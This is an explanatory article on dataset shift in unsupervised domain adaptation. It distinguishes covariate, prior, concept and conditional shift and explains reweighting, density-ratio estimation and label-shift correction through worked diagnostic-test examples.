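# Covariate, prior and concept shift: what unsupervised domain adaptation can and cannot correct

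## The problem and the three kinds of shift

Unsupervised domain adaptation is a group of machine-learning methods for using a model on unlabelled data that differ from its training data. The model takes an input x, such as the text of an email, and predicts a label y, such as spam or not spam. It learns from labelled examples, and textbook theory assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as those examples, but often they do not. In their 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that took a few years to develop, while the spam itself was changing. Similarly, some people who use a speech recogniser have accents that were missing from its training data, and a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may have quite different patients from the hospital that trained it.

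The formal setting has two distributions. The source, p_s(x,y), supplies the labelled training data. The target, p_t(x,y), is where the model has to work, and from it the learner gets inputs x only. The aim is a predictor h with low target error,

R_t(h) = E_t[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where E_t is the average over the target distribution and ℓ is a loss, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. R_t(h) is then the share of target cases that h gets wrong. The learner cannot compute it, because the formula contains target labels. The same average over the source is easy to estimate, and a source-only model, which minimises that average and ignores the target inputs, is the baseline for judging any adaptation. When adaptation leaves target accuracy below this baseline, the result is negative transfer.

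Unsupervised domain adaptation usually also requires that source and target share one set of labels and that the support of the source contain that of the target. MIT's lecture notes *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) state the first condition explicitly. A model that learned only cats and dogs cannot output "horse". *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) states the second, requiring that any pair (x,y) with positive probability in the target also have positive probability in the source. Even under these conditions, the source labels are useful for the target only if the two distributions have something in common, and each of the standard kinds of shift is an assumption about what that is.

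### Which factor changes

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs, and p(y), the prior, is the proportion of each class. The conditional p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given input, and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within a given class.

Covariate shift means that p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a pollster uses a sample full of students to learn to predict from age and schooling whether a person will vote. Students are among the easiest people for a university researcher to survey (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*), but the country as a whole is older. If people of the same age and schooling are as likely to vote inside the sample as outside it, only the mix of people differs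 between the sample (the source) and the country (the target).

Prior shift means that p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. For example, a clinic might train a model in summer to recognise flu from symptoms, then use it in winter. Flu is far more common in winter, but its symptoms are the same.

Concept shift means that p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different label or label probability. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, where the same fizzy drink is called soda in one region and pop in another. Job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness change in this way over time.

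Definitions of concept shift differ on whether p(x) must stay fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, for problems in which inputs cause labels, require p(x) to stay fixed while p(y|x) changes, and so do Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, put no condition on p(x). The wider definition is more useful for adaptation, because a change in p(y|x) makes source labels misleading whether or not p(x) also changes. It also makes shifts simple to categorize, since any change in the joint distribution is covariate shift if p(y|x) stays the same and concept shift if it changes.

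The best label for an input depends only on p(y|x), so under covariate shift the best possible classifier is the same in both domains. Covariate shift does harm when the source has few examples where the target has many, or when the model is too simple to fit p(y|x) everywhere and so fits it best where source inputs are common. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate harmful covariate shift with an example that doesn't meet the definition. They take two classes whose inputs follow bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5, move the second centre to 0.5 in the target, and show that the optimal boundary between the classes moves too. The boundary moves because shifting one class's inputs changes p(y|x), which covariate shift leaves unchanged.

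### Conditional shift

In conditional shift, p(x|y) changes, so members of the same class look different in the two domains, as dogs do in photographs and drawings. Lemberger and Panico treat a simpler version, in which the objects are the same but an unknown change of coordinates has altered the features describing them, as when a camera films the same things from another angle.

The name "conditional shift" comes from *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), which uses it in a narrower sense, where p(y) stays fixed and p(x|y) changes within certain constraints. If p(y) changes as well, the paper calls this generalized target shift. Without the constraints the problem is ill-posed, because source data and target inputs do not in general determine the target's p(x|y). *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) cites one family of changes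 for which they do determine it, those that only move and stretch the distribution of each class.

Conditional shift cuts across the three kinds, because its definition uses the other way of splitting the joint distribution. Prior shift excludes it by definition. Any shift that is not a prior shift must include it, for if p(x|y) stays put, p(y) is the only thing left to change. Covariate shift therefore usually brings conditional shift along. Bayes' rule gives the amount:

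p_t(x|y) = p_s(x|y) · [p_t(x) / p_s(x)] · [p_s(y) / p_t(y)].

p(x|y) stays the same only if the ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x) is constant within each class. In the pollster's case, p(x|y) changes because voters in the whole country are older than those in the student-heavy sample.

A small worked example shows how the quantities move together. Let the input be whether a patient coughs and the label whether the patient has flu. In the source, 10 per cent have flu, 80 per cent of flu patients cough, and so do 20 per cent of the rest. Four different things might then happen:

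- In the prior shift, an outbreak raises the share of flu to 40 per cent.
- In the covariate shift, the clinic advertises for people with coughs, and more of them come.
- In the concept shift, the same patients come but doctors adopt a wider definition of flu.
- In the conditional shift, a milder strain makes only 40 per cent of flu patients cough.

| | Patients who cough | Patients with flu | Flu among those who cough | Flu among those who do not | Coughing among flu patients | Coughing among the rest |
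|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 26% | 10% | 31% | 3% | 80% | 20% |
| Prior shift | 44% | 40% | 73% | 14% | 80% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 44% | 15% | 31% | 3% | 90% | 36% |
| Concept shift | 26% | 19% | 60% | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| Conditional shift | 22% | 10% | 18% | 8% | 40% | 20% |

In the rows for prior and covariate shift, 44 per cent of patients cough. A doctor who sees the coughs but not the diagnoses has the same evidence in both cases, although the true share of flu is 40 per cent in one and 15 per cent in the other. Tasche holds that nobody can tell prior shift from covariate shift from such data alone, and his earlier *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) warns that estimates made under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously. When the inputs are richer, target inputs can sometimes rule out prior shift, because it can account only for a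 new mixture of the old classes, whereas covariate shift can account for any change in p(x) inside the source's support.

### Where the kinds overlap

The table also shows that the kinds are not exclusive. In the row for prior shift, the chance that a coughing patient has flu rises from 31 to 73 per cent. Anyone who looked only at p(y|x) would call this concept shift, and by the wide definition would be right. The general formula, which Lemberger and Panico derive from Bayes' rule, is

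p_t(y|x) = w(y) p_s(y|x) / Σ_k w(k) p_s(k|x), with w(y) = p_t(y) / p_s(y),

where the sum runs over all classes k. Each source probability gets multiplied by the factor by which its class has grown or shrunk, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. What separates prior shift from other concept shifts is this very regular form. One number per class describes the whole change, however complicated the inputs are.

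Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with a continuous input, in which two classes follow normal distributions centred at −1.5 and 1.5, each with variance 0.5. The classes are equally common in the source, but the right-hand class makes up 80 per cent of the target. At x = 0, where the two densities are equal, the probability of the right-hand class rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the best boundary moves from 0 to about −0.23. A model trained only on the source keeps its boundary at 0 and so makes more errors on the target than necessary. At x = 2 the probability barely changes, because the label was already almost certain.

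Prior shift does not change p(y|x), however, if p_s(y|x) is always 0 or 1, meaning that the input determines the label, because multiplying by w(y) and rescaling then has no effect. The shift is then also a covariate shift, as Dive into Deep Learning notes. The exact condition is slightly weaker and requires only that classes that share any inputs grow or shrink by the same factor. When a shift is of both kinds, the textbook recommends treating it as a prior shift, because a handful of class proportions is much easier to handle than a distribution over images.

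Covariate shift does not imply prior shift. In a collection of pet photographs, the cats may change from mostly Siamese to mostly Persian while the labels remain certain and the share of cats stays constant. This is covariate shift with conditional shift but no prior shift.

How much the overlap matters depends on the task. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, observe that the image-recognition tasks common in adaptation research are close to deterministic, since a picture of a digit or an object nearly always has one right label. But a photograph leaves real uncertainty about a person's age, and the answer changes depending on whether one assumes covariate or prior shift.

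### Causes and effects

If target inputs seldom show which kind of shift has occurred, the choice needs another basis, usually causal direction. Following a taxonomy by Fawcett and Flach, Moreno-Torres and colleagues based their definitions on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. In medical diagnosis, the label causes the inputs because the disease produces the symptoms. Their example of the opposite direction is credit card fraud, where they argue that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud.

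The division rests on the idea that a causal mechanism tends to stay the same when the distribution of its causes changes. A flu outbreak makes more people sick without changing how flu affects the body, so p(x|y) is unchanged and prior shift is the natural model. When inputs cause labels, a change in the inputs leaves the mechanism p(y|x) unchanged, which is covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the causal direction part of the definition, so covariate shift can occur only when inputs cause labels, and prior shift only when labels cause inputs. They define concept shift as a change in the mechanism while the distribution of the cause stays the same. In diagnosis, this means that p(x|y) changes while p(y) stays fixed, which the 2013 paper calls conditional shift.

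This is a useful rule of thumb, and Tasche (2022) recommends it for choosing between the two models, crediting the machine-learning researcher Amos Storkey. It is too strict as a definition, partly because the causal direction is not always clear. In the fraud example, one could just as well say that a thief's possession of the card causes the odd purchases, which would mean that the label causes the inputs.

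Data collection can also cause shift. Lemberger and Panico trace prior shift to choosing training examples by label, for instance by taking equal numbers from every class, and covariate shift to choosing them by their features. This holds whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. A clinic that advertises for patients with coughs creates covariate shift in a diagnosis problem, where the strict definition rules it out.

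A third variable can cause a subtler problem. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives the example of a disease whose symptoms also depend on the patient's age. Among patients of the same age and diagnosis, symptoms are alike in source and target. But if the target population is older, the symptoms of the sick as a group are different, so p(x|y) changes even though the disease still causes symptoms in the same way.

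### The names

Researchers were working on these problems before the current terms existed. According to Tasche, statisticians had been estimating unknown class proportions under what amounts to prior shift since at least the 1960s. Survey researchers had also long reweighted samples that did not match the population. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in 2000, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*; "covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable. The paper considered sample surveys and designed experiments, in which the distribution of observed inputs differs from that of the population.

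In their 2009 collection, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues established "dataset shift" as the general term for any difference between the joint distributions in training and use, with covariate shift as a special case. In the opening chapter, Storkey distinguished simple covariate shift, prior probability shift, and several other situations, such as sample selection bias and imbalanced data, that later writers mostly regard as causes or mixtures of shifts. Moreno-Torres and colleagues added concept shift in 2012, as a new name for what others called concept drift.

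They did so because the literature used the terms inconsistently. In their survey, some papers defined covariate shift by an unchanged p(y|x), and one defined it by a changed p(y|x). Another gave two definitions, in different places, that were not equivalent. Several synonyms are still in use. Covariate shift is also called population drift. Prior shift is also called label shift, target shift, prior probability shift and global drift, and "label shift" is now probably the most common of these in machine learning. Concept shift may be called concept drift, functional relation change or class definition change, and some writers have used "concept drift" for dataset shift in general.

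The most important confusion today comes from deep learning, where many writers call any visible change in the inputs "covariate shift". Dive into Deep Learning defines the term correctly but illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. Tamang and colleagues use a dog on grass in training and a dog in a raincoat at test time. The source contains no cartoons, so the source data do not determine p(y|x) for them, even if one insists that p(y|x) is unchanged because a cartoon dog is a dog. Both examples lack the assumption that would make covariate shift tractable, which is that the source shows how to label the inputs found in the target. They are better thought of as conditional shifts with little or no shared support. Tamang and colleagues also stretch concept shift to cover new classes, such as a fox shown to a model of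 cats and dogs, which is a different problem because the source and target no longer share a label set.

In a third case, the shift is easy to misname. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from patients, but its healthy controls were students, who differed from the patients in age, hormones, diet and many other ways. The book warns of "extreme covariate shift" that conventional methods were unlikely to correct. The doubt about correction was justified, but this is concept shift in the wide sense, since p(y|x) differs even though the definition of the disease does not. In the company's data, blood with the marks of age came almost always from a sick man. Many of the older men the test is meant for are healthy, so the same blood calls for a different label probability. A correction for covariate shift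 would have assumed that p(y|x) in the source data was right, when that was the misleading part.

### Two remedies, and shifts that mix the kinds

Most adaptation methods belong to one of two families, one of which is reweighting. It gives source examples different weights in training so that together they resemble a sample from the target. The weight is p_t(x)/p_s(x) under covariate shift and p_t(y)/p_s(y) under prior shift, and the learner has to estimate it using the unlabelled target inputs.

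Alignment changes the inputs, or a representation z = g(x) that the model computes from them, until the source and target data look alike. It usually ignores labels, and a predictor trained on the aligned source examples is then used on the target data.

Real shifts can mix these kinds. Moreno-Torres and colleagues knew that both factors can change together, but set such cases aside because they considered them rarer than the others and impossible to solve. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), think they happen often. Several recent proposals try to cover mixed shifts while still assuming some structure.

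Factorizable joint shift, from He and colleagues, concerns the ratio of the joint distributions. It requires that

p_t(x,y) / p_s(x,y) = u(x) v(y)

for some function u of the input and some function v of the label. With v constant this is covariate shift, and with u constant it is prior shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, building on work by Dong and colleagues, shows that every such shift amounts to a prior shift followed by a covariate shift, and can equally be read in the reverse order. A closely related assumption in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the appearance of every class change by one common factor h(x), and is a case of the same thing.

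He and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that predicts people's health from their wealth. It learns from hospital patients, who are sicker and richer than the general public, but must make predictions for the public. In their simulation, methods for covariate shift, for prior shift and for alignment had losses between 0.771 and 0.773, slightly worse than the source-only model's 0.765. Their own method reached 0.626, close to the 0.600 of a model trained on target data.

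This result has a limitation, which He and colleagues partly acknowledge. The inputs alone cannot identify the right u and v, because setting u(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x) and v(y) = 1 always reproduces the target inputs, whatever the true u and v are. Tasche made this objection in 2022 and has repeated it since. To get around the problem, He and colleagues restricted u to a few different values. Their simulation suits this restriction very well, because the true u takes exactly two values, one for the rich and one for the poor.

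Under sparse joint shift, Chen and colleagues assume that the joint distribution of the label and a few features changes, while the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those few stays the same. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. After two years, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others, but the departing customers within each state look as they did before. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) points out that p(x), p(y), p(y|x) and p(x|y) can all change in such a case. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk single out a version in which the overall class proportions stay the same. Suppose a disease affects 20 per cent of younger people and 40 per cent of older people in the source, but 10 and 50 per cent in the target. If the two age groups are equally large, 30 per cent of people are ill in both populations,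 so a method that tests only for a change in overall proportions detects nothing to correct.

Unlike factorizable joint shift, a sparse joint shift can be recovered from target inputs under stated conditions. Chen and colleagues prove that the distributions of the unshifted features in each class must be linearly independent, and that this fails once more than half of the features are allowed to shift. Prior shift is always a sparse joint shift, with no shifted features, but covariate shift is one only in limited circumstances, as Tasche (2023) shows. Adopting the model to avoid choosing between prior and covariate shift therefore rules out most covariate shifts.

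## Correcting covariate and prior shift by reweighting

Covariate shift and prior shift each leave one factor of the joint distribution unchanged, which lets a learner estimate target error from source labels. For example, a diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 is positive for 90 per cent of ill people and negative for 80 per cent of healthy people. In the source, 10 per cent of patients are ill, so 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27 per cent of tests are positive. A third of the patients who test positive are ill (0.09/0.27), compared with 1.4 per cent of those who test negative (0.01/0.73). In the target, 41 per cent of tests are positive, and nobody has confirmed which patients are ill.

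### The weighting identity

Target error is an average over the target distribution. Multiplying and dividing by p_s(x,y) turns it into an average over the source:

R_t(h) = Σ p_t(x,y) ℓ(h(x),y)
= Σ p_s(x,y) · [p_t(x,y)/p_s(x,y)] · ℓ(h(x),y)
= E_s[w(x,y) ℓ(h(x),y)].

The sums run over all input-label pairs and become integrals when inputs are continuous. The ratio w(x,y) is the importance weight. In general it depends on target labels, which the learner lacks, but each of the two shifts simplifies it. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) cancels, leaving w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x). Under prior shift, p(x|y) cancels, leaving w(y) = p_t(y)/p_s(y). The learner then picks the h that minimises the weighted average loss on its n source examples, (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ(h(x_i), y_i).

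Suppose the test result is the only input and the shift is a covariate shift. A positive result has the weight 0.41/0.27 = 1.52 and a negative result 0.59/0.73 = 0.81. In the source, a rule that calls everyone with a positive test ill is wrong about the 18 per cent of patients who are healthy but test positive and the 1 per cent who are ill but test negative. Its target error is therefore 1.52 × 18 + 0.81 × 1 = 28.1 per cent, calculated without any target diagnoses.

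The identity holds only if p_s is positive wherever p_t is, because the weights divide by p_s (University of Pennsylvania, *Lecture 3*, 2024). Suppose 5 per cent of target patients are children and the source has only adults. The weights then average 0.95 instead of 1, and the weighted sum leaves out the children's errors. Better weights would not help, because the source has no children to weight. Prior shift has a milder condition, because p(x|y) is assumed to be the same in both domains. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) requires only that the training data include every class that occurs in the target.

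### Estimating the ratio of inputs

Under covariate shift the learner needs the ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x), and it has unlabelled inputs from both domains to estimate it. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing is unreliable, because densities are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, and small errors in the denominator produce large errors in the ratio. According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), estimating the ratio directly became the dominant strategy.

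Kernel mean matching is one direct method. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and it implicitly describes each input by a long list of features Φ(x). The method chooses weights that make the weighted source average of these features as close as possible to the target average:

minimise ‖ (1/n) Σ w_i Φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x'_j) ‖²,

where the x'_j are the m target inputs. In the test example there is only one feature to match, the share of positive results, and matching it gives the weights 1.52 and 0.81 again.

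Another method trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If c(x) is the probability that x came from the target, then

w(x) = (n/m) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

With 1,000 patients from each domain, the source has 270 positive tests and the target has 410. A good classifier gives c = 410/680 = 0.60 for a positive test, and the formula again gives 1.52. Conveniently, this approach works with any classifier that outputs good probabilities. But if the domains are easy to tell apart, c(x) is close to 0 or 1 nearly everywhere, and the ratio becomes very sensitive to small errors in c(x). Telescoping estimation addresses this by inserting intermediate distributions between source and target and multiplying the smaller ratios between neighbours.

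### The cost of large weights

A weighted average is an unbiased estimate of target error if the weights are right, but it may be a very noisy one, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate it. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² ≈ n / E_s[w²].

This is roughly the number of unweighted examples that would give an equally precise average. In the test example, E_s[w²] is 1.10 under covariate shift, so 1,000 labelled patients are equivalent to about 910 unweighted ones. The same formula applies to prior shift. The Pennsylvania lecture describes a training set with ten equally common classes and a target in which half the images show cars. Cars then have a weight of 5 and the other classes 0.56 each, so 1,000 training images are equivalent to 360 unweighted ones.

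The effective sample size can fall much further when inputs are continuous. If the source is a standard normal distribution and the target is the same distribution shifted by δ standard deviations, E_s[w²] equals exp(δ²). A shift of one standard deviation reduces 1,000 examples to an effective 368, a shift of two reduces them to 18, and a shift of three leaves less than one. The support condition holds in all these cases because both distributions cover the whole line, but weighting is useless in practice when the shift is large. If the target is a normal distribution with the source's mean but at least twice its variance, E_s[w²] is infinite.

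The loss compounds across inputs. When five independent inputs each move by one standard deviation, the 1,000 examples are worth about 7.

### When weighting matters under covariate shift

Covariate shift leaves the best possible classifier unchanged, so a model flexible enough to choose freely at every x will, with unlimited data, learn that classifier with or without weights. In the test example, the rule with the fewest errors calls every patient healthy, because even among patients who test positive, only one in three is ill. That rule is wrong for 10 per cent of source patients and 14.5 per cent of target patients. The error rises because the target has more hard cases, and adaptation cannot reduce it.

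Weighting matters when the model is too simple to fit the true function everywhere. Suppose y = x², source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and target inputs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The best straight line for the source is x − 1/6, which falls well below the curve near x = 1. Weighting gives source examples below 0.5 a weight of 0 and the rest a weight of 2, and the fitted line becomes 1.5x − 0.54. This reduces the mean squared error in the target by a factor of 16. A quadratic model would fit the curve exactly with or without weights, so weighting would only discard half of the examples.

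Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, describe the same division in the research literature. If a model has a fixed number of parameters and the correct form, unweighted maximum likelihood on the source is already as efficient as possible for large samples, so adaptation is unnecessary. If the form is wrong, the source fit is biased for the target, and weighting is the standard remedy. They study an intermediate case, in which a very flexible model contains the true function but needs regularisation (a penalty on complexity) to avoid fitting noise. The best penalty for the source may be wrong for the target when the target is concentrated where source examples are scarce.

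Weill and Wang's remedy selects a model without using weights. They split the source data in half and train candidate models with different penalties on one half. On the other half they train a separate model with a very small penalty, and use it to predict label probabilities for the unlabelled target inputs. They then choose the candidate that agrees best with those probabilities. They keep the separate model's penalty small because bias in the predicted probabilities would distort the ranking of the candidates more than noise would. They prove guarantees for this method under covariate shift and state that the guarantees do not extend to concept shift, where source labels need not carry any information about the target's p(y|x).

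### Deep networks

Weighting can lose its effect entirely in large neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit almost any training set. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had vanished for most of the weights. On average, 82 per cent of the differently weighted networks gave a test image the same label, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is based on majority votes over nine runs, which remove some of the randomness.

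Byrd and Lipton base their explanation on earlier theory about linear models. Weights affect how a model trades some errors against others, but there are no such trade-offs when it classifies every training example correctly. When a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent with the usual loss moves towards the line with the widest margin on either side. The positions of the nearest points determine this line, whatever the points' weights. Byrd and Lipton found similar behaviour in larger networks and in a language model trained to recognise paraphrases.

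L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton considered regularisation an unsatisfactory fix because the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights matter, and the weighting identity does not determine that strength. When they simulated a change in class proportions across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, weighting helped at first, but the benefit faded with further training.

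Later work largely supported Byrd and Lipton's findings. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) showed that weights affect the speed of convergence for linear models on separable data, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also saw the effect of weighting fade. But *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) suggests that weights can still help when training stops after a finite number of steps, by influencing the margin and the balance between source and target. Byrd and Lipton used only class weights, so their evidence on covariate shift is indirect, although the argument about separable data applies to weights of any kind.

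### Unbounded ratios and irrelevant inputs

Two papers from 2026 address the problem of large weights. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe that most theory assumes either that the ratio is bounded or that the learner knows it exactly. In their example of an unbounded ratio, the source is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the target has density −log x, so the weight grows without limit as x approaches 0. An unbounded ratio can still leave a usable sample. Here E_s[w²] is only 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual size.

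Their method compares the target with a mixture of the two domains:

φ(x) = p_t(x) / [α p_t(x) + (1 − α) p_s(x)],

where α lies between 0 and 1. This relative ratio cannot exceed 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate. The method cuts the estimate off a little below that limit and converts it back with w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ). The cut-off is important because the conversion magnifies errors at the top of the range. With α = 1/2, a relative ratio of 1.98 corresponds to a weight of 99, and one of 1.99 to a weight of 199. Liu and colleagues prove near-optimal rates of convergence for regression, provided that the ratio has a finite moment of order above 2 and that the number of unlabelled inputs grows as a power of the number of labelled ones. The moment condition excludes cases like the normal target with twice the source's variance.

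*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that many of the inputs that shift may be unrelated to the label. In the example of five shifting inputs, suppose only one affects the label. Weights based on all five reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 7, while weights based on the relevant input reduce it only to 368, and both give the same expected target error. The method therefore learns a representation z = g(x) from source labels, estimates the ratio of the two domains' densities over z, and trains a weighted predictor on z.

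With p inputs and a d-dimensional representation, the bound on the excess error improves from about n^(−β/(2β+p)) to n^(−β/(2β+d)), where n is the sample size and β measures the smoothness of the functions involved. If β = 2, p = 100 and d = 5, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, increasing the data 10,000-fold lowers the old bound by 16 per cent and the new one by 87 per cent. In experiments on six data sets, the method had higher average accuracy than four variants that each left out some part of it.

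All this depends on the representation z being sufficient, meaning that x gives no further information about y once z is known. Otherwise, a covariate shift in x can become a concept shift in z. For example, a representation that keeps a patient's test result but drops age gives the same z to young and old patients with the same result, even if their risks of illness differ. If the target has more old patients, p(y|z) changes even though p(y|x) does not, and weighting on z cannot correct the shift. Jiao and colleagues include the resulting error in their general bound, but a learner cannot measure it without target labels.

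### Class proportions from a confusion matrix

Correcting prior shift requires only one weight per class, a much smaller estimation problem than a ratio over all inputs. The target class proportions are unknown, but a classifier's predictions on target inputs contain information about them. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia model trained on data in which 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease. For several months the model classifies about 0.1 per cent of patients as having pneumonia, but in January this rises to 5 per cent.

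To get from predicted to true proportions, let ŷ be the predicted class. A prediction depends only on x, and p(x|y) is the same in both domains, so the classifier makes each kind of mistake equally often within a class. This gives

p_t(ŷ=i) = Σ_j p_s(ŷ=i | y=j) p_t(y=j) = Σ_j C_ij w_j,

where C_ij = p_s(ŷ=i, y=j) is the confusion matrix, the share of source cases that belong to class j and receive the prediction i. The learner estimates C from labelled source data that it did not use for training. It reads the left-hand side off the target predictions and solves for the weights, w = C⁻¹μ, where μ is the list of predicted shares.

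For the diagnostic test, the equations are

0.41 = 0.09 w(ill) + 0.18 w(healthy)
0.59 = 0.01 w(ill) + 0.72 w(healthy).

Their solution is w(ill) = 3 and w(healthy) = 0.78, so the target prevalence is 3 × 10 = 30 per cent. A shortcut for two classes is to subtract the false positive rate from the share of positive predictions and divide by the difference between sensitivity and false positive rate, which gives (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3. If the pneumonia model catches half of all cases, the same arithmetic suggests that almost 10 per cent of the January patients have pneumonia. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used an estimator of this kind as early as 1966.

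The method works under three conditions: the shift must be a prior shift, every target class must occur in the source, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. For two classes, the last condition only means that the classifier is more likely to say "ill" about one group than about the other. The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated, since the matrix measures its mistakes and the equations undo them. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones as the samples grow, with an error of at most

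‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where k is the number of classes, n and m are the source and target sample sizes, c is a constant, and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, which is zero when the classifier cannot tell some of the classes apart.

A poor classifier makes the estimate noisy. Among 100 target patients, the share of positive tests has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7 raises this to about 7 points for the prevalence estimate, even if the clinic knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 50 points. The formula can also give an impossible prevalence, such as −7 per cent if 15 per cent of the target tests were positive. With a large sample, this would be evidence against prior shift, because no mixture of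 the old classes produces fewer than 20 per cent positives. A later variant, regularised learning under label shifts, reduces the noise by pulling the weights towards 1.

### Correcting probabilities, and expectation-maximisation

Once the learner has the weights, it can retrain the model with them or leave the model alone and correct its outputs. The correction uses the formula for p_t(y|x) under prior shift from the previous section. Suppose a model that combines the test with other symptoms gives a patient a source probability of 0.25 of being ill. With a target prevalence of 30 per cent this becomes

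3 × 0.25 / (3 × 0.25 + 0.78 × 0.75) = 0.56.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, here 3.86, so anyone with a source probability above 0.21 is now more likely to be ill than not. It needs no retraining and avoids the problem Byrd and Lipton saw, where the effect of importance weights fades during training, but it requires the source probabilities to be correct.

In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, used the same formula to estimate the class proportions themselves. Correct target probabilities must average to the target proportions, but the proportions are needed to correct the probabilities. Their solution was to alternate between the two, which is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

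1. Start with the source class proportions.
2. Correct the probabilities for every target case, using the current proportions.
3. Average the corrected probabilities to get new proportions, and return to step 2 until they stop changing.

For the diagnostic test, the first average is 0.41 × 0.333 + 0.59 × 0.014 = 14.5 per cent. Further rounds of EM give 18.9, 22.7, 25.4 and 27.2 per cent, approaching 30. The first round applies the source probabilities unchanged to the target inputs, which is the correct method under covariate shift. The first average is therefore the covariate-shift estimate, and the limit of 30 per cent is the prior-shift estimate.

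The procedure finds the proportions under which the observed target inputs are most likely. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that this likelihood is concave in the weights, so every local maximum is a global one and the procedure will not get stuck in the way Saerens and colleagues warned it might. However, EM only rescales probabilities, so it cannot correct a case where the model assigns a class zero probability for some input. That probability stays at zero, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) points out.

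Saerens and colleagues listed three requirements: the source probabilities must be reasonably accurate, only the class proportions may change, and the target sample must be large enough. Garg and colleagues made the first requirement precise. EM approaches the right weights if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from its probabilities, is invertible. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if, among all source cases given the same set of class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. Developers usually have to calibrate neural networks by adjusting their outputs on held-out source data.

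Miscalibration can cause large errors in EM's estimate of the target prevalence. Suppose a model gives patients who test positive a 0.5 probability of being ill, but only a third of such patients in the source are ill. EM then estimates the target prevalence at 39 per cent instead of 30. The confusion-matrix method still gives 30, because it uses only the test result and how often each result occurs in each group.

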